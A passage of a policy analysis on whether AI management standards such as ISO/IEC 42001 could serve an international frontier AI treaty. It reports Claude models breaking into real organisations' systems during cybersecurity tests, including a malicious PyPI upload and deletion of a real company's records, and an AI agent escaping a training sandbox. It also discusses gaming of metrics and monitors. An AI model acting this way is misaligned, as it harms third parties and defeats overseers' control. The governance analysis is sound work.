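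The draft is now a finished standard, EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard supporting the AI Act. As with the toy safety standards in *Public.Resource.Org*, companies that meet it get a presumption of compliance, but only if the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This is an indicative reference through an official list. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does not give companies this benefit because it is not one of the standards the EU chose to support the Act.

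Although ISO/IEC 23894 has a European edition, JTC 21 is also writing a separate standard, prEN 18228, for the Act's risk management requirements. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that prEN 18228 was still a working draft, as were the planned standards on cybersecurity, bias, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

EN 18286 would make a poor substitute for ISO/IEC 42001 in a worldwide treaty. It is tied to the AI Act, so countries outside the EU would in effect be adopting parts of a law they had no say in. It also has no track record, since the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

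ISO/IEC 42001 might still be adequate for a treaty with more general duties, despite the EU's decision. The AI Office compared it with only one law, which SC 42 had not written it to support. Negotiators could copy the EU's method of first deciding what developers must do and then checking whether a standard covers it. If none did, they could ask for a new one. Governments cannot order ISO and IEC to write it, but SC 42 has already accepted a project that the OECD proposed, so an international body can at least get work onto the committee's programme.

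### When new editions might appear

In December 2026, the 2023 editions of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 were still current, and SC 42 did not appear to have started revising either. The working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 has only a loose plan for revising its standards. In SC 42's business plan of September 2025, the group lists an "assessment of possible revision" of its existing standards as a task both for the next 36 months and for five or more years ahead.

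SC 42 has five years from publication to decide whether to keep or revise a first edition, which gives it until February 2028 for ISO/IEC 23894 and December 2028 for ISO/IEC 42001. It may act sooner, and the revision of ISO 31000 is a good reason to do so for ISO/IEC 23894. But if it began revising ISO/IEC 42001 only at the end of 2028 and took three years, the second edition would come out around the end of 2031. Developers under a treaty signed in 2027 would then follow the 2023 text for more than four years, whether the reference was static or dynamic.

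## Can these standards say anything about the dangerous capabilities of frontier models?

Much of the interest in an AI treaty comes from concern that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, might help people make weapons or break into computer networks. A standard could require developers to look for such dangers, and could also limit how much danger they may accept. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 help developers look for dangers but set no limits. A treaty that relied on them alone would have no limit under either a static or a dynamic reference, because no edition contains one.

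### Looking for a danger and limiting it

A hygiene rule might require restaurants to check and record their fridge temperatures every morning. Unless another rule sets a temperature above which the food can't be served, a restaurant could record 15°C every day, serve the food and still comply.

ISO/IEC 42001 mostly sets procedures for an organisation to follow. The impact assessment under clause 6.1.4 has to cover foreseeable misuse. This is useful for frontier models because a developer has to consider how criminals might use its model, even if it built the model for honest programmers. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the organisation writes the criteria. No clause states a level of danger at which a developer must stop training a model, keep it from the public or warn a government.

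ISO/IEC 23894 sets no limits either, and its advice on where to look for risks suits older kinds of AI better. Its annex on sources of risk covers matters such as complex environments, hardware problems, lack of transparency and immature technology. These are mostly reasons a system might perform poorly. A model that performs well could still give a terrorist correct instructions for a weapon, and a developer working through the annex could miss that risk.

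### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition that covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. ISO/IEC 42001 shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty", but clause 6.1.2 still requires organisations to identify risks that help or hinder their own AI objectives.

Suppose a company sells a model that finds flaws in software, and its objectives are to earn money and protect its reputation. If the model is better at hacking than expected, this is partly a positive effect under the ISO definition, because more customers may want it. If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital, the harm to patients counts to the extent that it affects the company's objectives, for example through lawsuits and bad publicity.

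Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under this definition, harm to the patients counts directly, whatever the company's objectives are. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, has a very similar definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its structure from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because Guide 51 concentrates on protecting people from harm.

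The difference is easy to exaggerate, because a company can make public safety one of its objectives, and the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the people affected. The AI Act's definition also sets no limit on acceptable risk. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but a government might reasonably tolerate one and forbid the other.

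The EU's planned risk management standard, prEN 18228, will not fill this gap for frontier models. According to Nannini and colleagues, it requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, which is relevant to AI agents. But it supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

### SC 42's own list of gaps

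SC 42 has itself identified gaps in its standards. On 29 October 2024 it circulated a proposal for a new Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI. The proposed project leader came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

ISO/IEC's 2024 proposal, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, compares the planned guidance with 16 existing or planned documents. It finds that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not provide controls related to the risks of generative AI systems". It also finds that ISO/IEC 23894 lacks objectives and sources of risk specific to generative AI, and gives too little detail on the consequences and likelihood of those risks. According to the proposal, existing ISO standards do not identify who is responsible for dealing with the risks of generative AI.

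The wording about ISO/IEC 42001 is a little too strong. Its controls are general, so an organisation can apply the ones on testing or impact assessment to a chatbot as it would to any other AI system, but none are written specifically for generative AI. The proposers also had a reason to emphasise the gaps, since they needed national bodies to vote for a new project.

Even so, the proposal covers dangers that worry governments. It warns that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users cause harm without specialised training, and gives malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge as examples. One objective in the accompanying outline, which uses an ISO template, is that the knowledge an AI system generates should pose "no catastrophic threat" to people, society or the environment. Another part of the outline covers "uncontrollable model autonomy", including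 models that act differently when people are supervising them.

This would give developers better advice on what to look for, but the outline still set no limits. Under the outline, developers should "fully consider" the effects on society of easier access to CBRN information, but it doesn't specify what they should do if those effects are serious. The same objective covers obscene content and emotional dependence on chatbots, which call for very different safeguards. The clauses on consequences, likelihood, risk treatment and controls were empty headings, which is normal for an outline, and SC 42 has had time to fill them in since.

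The project is moving slowly. It was at the start of the preparatory stage on 21 July 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the ISO/IEC project. The institute's later entry shows that SC 42 began consulting on a committee draft on 8 May 2026, and ISO lists the project at the same stage. The latest target date on the proposal form is 20 January 2027. The specification also depends on the amendment that adds generative AI to SC 42's vocabulary standard. The European catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) gives the amendment's publication date as 17 March 2027.

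A treaty could not rely on TS 25568 to solve the problem, because the document will offer guidance, which inspectors would find as hard to enforce as ISO/IEC 23894. It is also meant for organisations of every type and size that develop or use generative AI, from a shop with a chatbot to the developer of a frontier model.

### What researchers find missing

Frontier models cause difficulties that a supplement on generative AI might not solve. Ziosi and colleagues listed the open problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They describe ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as mainly addressing narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. A bank can list most of the ways its loan software might go wrong, but this is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, because customers adapt the model and connect it to other software in ways the developer may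 never see.

They found that methods for predicting misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Responsibility is also hard to divide. ISO/IEC 42001 expects an organisation to determine its role, such as developer, provider or user, but one frontier AI company may have several of these roles, and a customer that retrains a model becomes partly a developer. Standards also expect organisations to consider how well their safeguards work, but many safeguards for frontier models are so new that there is little evidence of their effectiveness.

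Established industries often define acceptable risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. Frontier AI companies more often use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which particular safeguards apply. They may also judge a model by its "marginal risk", the extra risk it adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. For example, if a company allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk nearly doubles after seven new models (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), even though every model passes. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have no clear grounds to reject this rule, because the standard lets the company choose its own criteria.

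SC 42 could fix some of these problems, but not all, by writing better guidance. Ziosi and colleagues attribute some of them to a lack of scientific consensus, for example on how to design tests that stay valid as models improve. A committee that works by consensus can't settle such a question by voting, so it can either wait for the research or publish something general enough for everyone to accept.

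### Auditing a developer whose model can hack

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these, a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The institute reports that the model succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

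Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that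 the UK's cyber security agency still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate develops a model with the same abilities. The table shows what an auditor could ask for under the main clauses and controls, and what the company would still decide for itself.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | What the auditor could ask for | What the company decides |
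|---|---|---|
| 4.3 Scope | A written scope for the management system | Whether the scope includes unreleased models |
| 5.2 AI policy | A policy from top management | Whether the policy mentions hacking |
| 6.1.1 Risk criteria | Written criteria for acceptable risk | How much hacking ability is acceptable |
| 6.1.2 and 8.2 Risk assessment | A new assessment after a significant change, such as a more capable model | How likely and how serious an attack would be |
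| 6.1.3 and 8.3 Risk treatment | A treatment plan, and management's approval of the remaining risk | Which safeguards to use, and whether the remaining risk is too high |
| 6.1.4 and 8.4 Impact assessment | An assessment of the effects on society, including foreseeable misuse | What to do if the effects could be severe |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Records of the company's tests and the criteria for using them | Which tests to run and what result counts as a pass |
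| A.8.4 Communicating incidents | A plan for telling users about incidents | Whether to tell governments, unless a law or contract requires it |
| 9 and 10 Review and improvement | Internal audits, management reviews and corrections | Whether to change a limit that the model has exceeded |

The audit would be useful if the company had been careless. If its impact assessment did not mention hacking, an auditor could cite the UK results and record a nonconformity, because such misuse is clearly foreseeable. The auditor could also object if the company had assessed an earlier model and assumed the findings still applied.

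But like the company that accepted its hiring software's age gap, a developer could rate the risk of attacks on hospitals as severe, accept it under its own criteria, release the model with weak safeguards and still pass.

Timing is another weakness. Surveillance audits normally happen once a year, but the advance from The Last Ones to Zero Energy took less than eight months. The company has to reassess the risk when it develops a more capable model, but the auditor might not see that assessment until after the model's release.

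### A certified developer and its incidents

Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received accredited ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification for "our AI management system" (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. The announcement does not name any models or products, whereas AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists four AI services that its certificate covers. It is therefore unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic's certified system includes unreleased research models, or tests that outside partners build.

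Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was probably still valid in 2026, since certificates usually last three years. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an industry register entry, has included the company under that standard since October 2025.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions asked the model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. As is usual in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic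 adds to its public versions.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

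Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and had no solution within its scope.

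This does not show that Anthropic breached ISO/IEC 42001 or that its certificate was worthless, because the standard requires a company to manage its risks and does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Anthropic's response was much like what clause 10 requires after a failure. It notified the organisations affected, searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, added new tests and set stricter rules for outside partners. A company with no system for reviewing failures might never have searched for similar cases. But Anthropic might have done all this without a certificate, and one company's experience cannot show whether certification makes such incidents more or less common.

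Still, a treaty inspector who saw the certificate in early 2026 could not have learned from it that a Claude model might attack real companies during a test. Anthropic had not discovered this through its own checks either.

Some of the standard's controls were relevant to what went wrong. An auditor could have used the supplier controls to ask who was responsible for ensuring that the test network was cut off from the internet. But this would have helped only if the certificate's scope included the tests and the auditor had thought to ask. A treaty that used the standard for frontier developers would do well to specify this scope in its own text: "The scope of the management system shall include unreleased models and any tests that other organisations carry out on them."

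### Adding limits from outside the standard

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly say that its critics expect too much of a management system standard. Other industries also separate the rules for managing safety from the limits on danger. Airlines, for example, run safety management systems to look for hazards, train staff and investigate accidents, while separate rules limit how often aircraft may fail.

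Ziosi and colleagues give an example from American aviation, where failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, a failure at exactly that rate would occur about once every 20 years. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A company's management system can help it stay within such limits and keep evidence that it has.

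ISO/IEC 42001 could work the same way. Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which could include those of a national law implementing a treaty. The treaty could also limit the company's freedom to write its own criteria: "For the purposes of clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, developers shall treat as unacceptable every risk listed in the Annex to this Agreement."

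The Annex might list the release of a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, unless an approved tester has found its safeguards adequate. The company in the earlier example, which rated the risk as severe and released its model anyway, would then fail the audit. The auditor could judge compliance without deciding how much hacking ability is too much, by checking only that the approved tester had examined the model, that the company had received the results before release, and that the safeguards in use were the ones tested.

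A limit that the company sets for itself is less reliable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. If OpenAI made the threshold part of a certified management system, an auditor could check whether staff had followed it. But OpenAI could also raise the threshold, and the auditor would then check against the new one.

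The comparison with aviation has its own problem, which is that AI has no equivalent of the failure rate per flight hour. A capability threshold measures what a model can do, and the harm it causes also depends on other things. For one type of attack, a simple estimate would be:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that the attack then succeeds × damage from a successful attack*

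The Zero Energy result helps with only the third of these figures, and only for a network without active defenders. Two companies could have equally capable models but create very different risks if one restricted access and the other let anyone download its model. Ziosi and colleagues likewise criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting outside factors, such as who might want to carry out an attack.

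Very low failure rates are also hard to prove by testing. To be 95% confident that safeguards fail less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million independent attempts without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attempt they had made, and real attackers would look for others. So a treaty would probably have to use capability thresholds for now, even though they are only a rough guide to risk.

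The treaty would also need people who can test models for dangerous capabilities. Certifiers who meet ISO/IEC 42006 may still be unable to build a realistic network and measure how well a model attacks it. The AI Security Institute designed its harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and few certification firms are likely to have such help. The treaty would therefore have to name the bodies that may run the tests, and require developers to give them access to a model before release.

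## What else could a treaty refer to for frontier risks?

ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 set no limits on dangerous capabilities, so negotiators would have to find limits and test methods in other texts or write their own. Governments called for common standards on frontier AI several times in the second half of 2026 but did not name any. Some texts were written specifically for frontier models, but most let developers set the limits.

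### What governments have asked for

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with technical standards and test methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". A dynamic reference, which this wording seems to call for, updates only when the responsible committee revises the standard, and SC 42 may not publish a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001 before 2031.

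The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This promise works like a listed reference with a separate list in each country. One authority could recognise ISO/IEC 42001 while another required tests of hacking ability, and developers in both countries would be keeping the same promise.

Governments have published slightly different versions of the declaration. The Dutch version lists nine countries and nine companies. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. According to the Canadian version, the statement is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list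 verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian text omits the word. This hardly matters in a political declaration, but in a treaty it could lead governments to dispute whether they had agreed to inspections.

Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

An earlier appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), went further on institutions. In the call, published on 21 September, leaders asked governments to coordinate common standards. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders did not suggest any thresholds or say who should set them. A day later, the supporters included 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government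 publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

China has been building an organisation of its own. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The ministry's account does not mention standards, but *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body for former Soviet states, lists "harmonizing technical standards" as one of the organisation's main functions. This could mean encouraging members to adopt ISO and IEC standards or writing alternatives. By November the organisation had 38 founding members and was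 still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

A treaty that required developers to follow "common international standards" could therefore face rival claims about which standards those are. Kazakhstan, which signed the Shanghai agreement and supported the September call, might have to choose between them.

### Standards in existing AI and digital agreements

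Existing agreements offer little to copy. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) requires its parties to manage the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but its articles name no technical standard. Only the explanatory report, which does not bind the parties, discusses standards as one way to check whether AI systems are trustworthy.

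The convention borrows its definition of an AI system from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. The drafters copied the definition into the convention with small changes instead of referring to the OECD's text. This has the same effect as a static reference, since a later OECD revision would not change the convention. Readers also don't have to look up another document. Copying works well for a sentence or two, but negotiators could not easily copy a whole ISO standard, because of its length and copyright.

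The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, has an article on AI. The parties agree to "endeavour" to take internationally recognised principles or guidelines into account when they adopt frameworks for governing AI. The article does not identify these guidelines by name or date, so the reference could cover later ones. Whether it does has little practical importance, because the parties only promise to make an effort. It would matter much more in a treaty that required developers to stop releasing a model.

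### Texts written for frontier models

The table compares five candidates. A treaty could refer to any of them, at least in principle.

| Candidate | Who writes it | How it changes | Does it limit capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | Independent experts convened by the European Commission's AI Office | Through reviews that the AI Office encourages | It requires companies to set their own risk tiers |
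| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | When the developer decides | Often, but each company chooses its own thresholds |
| Test methods from the network of AI institutes | Government bodies that test AI | Through new joint work, without formal editions | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | SC 42, on a proposal from Singapore | Through ISO and IEC votes | No, it covers test methods |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | The White House and six American companies | By a new agreement, or a federal law that replaces it | It concerns companies' controls and audits |

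**The EU code of practice.** The EU published its code for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models and covers four main dangers: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

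The code improves on ISO/IEC 42001 because developers must state in advance what level of ability would worry them. But they still choose the level themselves, so two companies could set very different tiers for hacking and both follow the code, as long as they can justify their choices to the AI Office.

A static reference to the July 2025 text would work. Anyone can read the code for free, and the four dangers are not specific to Europe. The treaty would have to name a body other than the AI Office to receive companies' reports. A dynamic reference would be harder for other countries to accept, since experts chosen by an EU institution could then change duties worldwide. Brazil objected to much the same arrangement in the aircraft dispute. The code may also be temporary, because the AI Act lets companies rely on it only until a harmonised European standard is available.

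A treaty could refer to company frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks with thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. These frameworks contain the kind of limit that ISO standards lack, but they are written by the companies that the treaty is supposed to restrain.

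A dynamic reference to developers' own safety frameworks would let a developer change its treaty duties by revising its framework. In the April 2025 version of its framework, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be a reasonable policy for a company acting alone, but if every company had such a clause, one release without those safeguards could loosen the rules for all of them.

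A static reference would stop developers from raising or removing the thresholds in their frameworks, but the treaty would have to list a dated document for every developer, and the list would not cover companies founded later. It would be simpler to require each developer to deposit its framework with a treaty body and to add a clause such as "A developer shall not raise or remove a threshold in its deposited framework without the approval of the Conference of the Parties." Developers could still tighten their limits at any time.

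A treaty could refer to **shared test methods**, because a capability threshold is meaningful only if people agree on how to test for it. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt, a laboratory that allows ten attempts has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a laboratory that allows a hundred has a 99% chance. If the treaty banned models that "can break into" the network, the first laboratory would probably pass this model and the second would almost certainly fail it.

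The signatories of the Paris Declaration want the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to help make such results comparable. The network connects government institutes that test AI. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The institutes have valuable experience, and some can handle secret information about weapons, which a standards committee open to companies could not easily do. But they are not a standards organisation, and a treaty could not refer to "the latest edition" of their methods because they don't publish in editions. Negotiators could instead attach one agreed protocol to the treaty as a dated annex.

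SC 42 is working on the same problem. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 to standardise two ways of testing generative AI, so that organisations in different countries can reproduce and compare results. The two methods are benchmarking, in which testers score a model on a set of tasks, and red teaming, in which they try to make it misbehave. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended the April 2026 SC 42 meeting in Singapore that considered the proposal.

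Once published, ISO/IEC 42119-8 could be useful to a treaty, but only with a limit set elsewhere. As in the tobacco case, a dynamic reference to the test method could still loosen a limit that the treaty had fixed. For example, a revision that cut the number of attempts from a hundred to ten would let more models pass, even though no government had voted to relax the limit.

Publishing a test in full also makes it easier for developers to train a model to pass it. In the Paris Declaration, signatories promise to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations. So a standard can describe how to design and report a test, but the tasks themselves may have to stay secret. Governments would then need to trust the people who hold them.

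On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the **Joint Commitment**, a voluntary agreement, at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. According to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), it also provides for oversight by company boards and leaves room for later federal legislation.

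The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI is attractive mainly for its signatories, since Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Declaration, but it would be a weak reference for a treaty. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, which means the standard does not exist yet. An independent auditor needs something to audit against, and the commitment's promises are only "morally binding" and were not drafted as enforceable rules. Other governments would also have little reason to adopt a text that one government negotiated with its own companies, and even less reason to accept future versions automatically.

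### A limit on perplexity

None of these texts sets a single limit for all developers. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might supply one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. To measure its perplexity, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

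*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N*

Researchers also call this figure the pretraining loss, and lower is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.70, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 50% on average (a geometric mean, e^−0.70 ≈ 0.497).

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

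OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so a treaty would have to settle these questions.

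One advantage of perplexity is that it might reveal a powerful model before anyone knows what the model can do, whereas a test for hacking detects only hacking ability. Perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Measuring perplexity also improves on measuring the computing power used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the calculations could stay below that threshold, but the progress would still show in its models' perplexity.

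### What perplexity misses

Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing its data and called loss an "excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Both companies would be subject to any limit, so neither is neutral, but the figures support Kaplan's main objection.

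Perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and gets feedback on the results. According to a Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

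Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If a treaty had set a perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023, developers could have made nearly all of that period's progress without reaching it. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so perplexity would have given more warning in 2026 than in 2024.

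Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scores at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models' scores did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, two years of progress under a limit would equal about one year without it. Ivanov warns that it might not hold, especially if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

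Kaplan expects that push and thinks it could make AI less safe. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If companies relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, they might build models that were no more capable but harder to trust.

### Why a fixed number invites gaming

A perplexity limit would give developers a reason to want worse scores, because models with high perplexity would be permitted. Getting a worse score is usually easier than getting a better one, since students can lower their exam results just by writing down wrong answers. Kaplan argues that developers could change their training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

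The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If the first divides the text into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 910 / 1,300 = 0.70. If the second divides it into 1,600 shorter tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.57. With a limit of 0.70, the first model would be exactly at the limit and the second far beyond it. Davidmanheim points out that this is a real difficulty because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A company could also exploit it by dividing the same text into 1,000 longer tokens, which would raise the figure to 0.91.

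Negotiators can fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models the same result. They would also have to specify the test text, keep it out of the training data and say when in training to measure the loss. Each rule closes one loophole, but developers know their systems far better than treaty drafters do and would have a strong financial reason to find another. A static reference gives them years to look, because the parties cannot easily change the rule once someone finds a way around it.

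Several measures are harder to game than one. Kaplan would also track a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company that concealed its progress in pretraining might still reveal it in one of these measures. The treaty would then need a rule for combining them. Requiring a model to stay within every limit could let a single faulty measure block a harmless model, while using an average could let a company offset a dangerous result on one measure with a good result on another.

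### Why a moving limit becomes negotiable

If developers will eventually find a way around any fixed number, a treaty could let the number change. Ivanov's result suggests that a perplexity limit would have to become stricter every year to hold capability steady. Altman and Brockman want the limits to become looser as safeguards improve. Both changes could be sensible, but a limit that can change gives companies and governments a reason to argue about it every time a model comes close to it.

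In that argument, the developer would hold most of the evidence and have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a restricted computing environment), and that the pause had a "real competitive cost". A company in that position would want to believe that its safeguards were now good enough. Its government might agree if it feared that a rival country was catching up.

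A precise condition for moving the limit would leave less to negotiate. For example, the limit could move once a monitoring system catches at least 99% of the harmful actions that independent testers plant in a model's work. But developers could train their monitors on the kinds of action that testers usually plant, and reach 99% without getting any better at catching new kinds of harmful action.

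## How can one treaty combine static and dynamic references?

As the perplexity debate suggests, developers have time to find a way around a fixed limit and a reason to argue about one that changes. Negotiators could instead draw on several existing systems that allow a technical text to change while governments keep some control over which changes bind them. These systems differ mainly in who has to act when a new edition appears and what applies if nobody acts.

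### Codes that change only through the treaty

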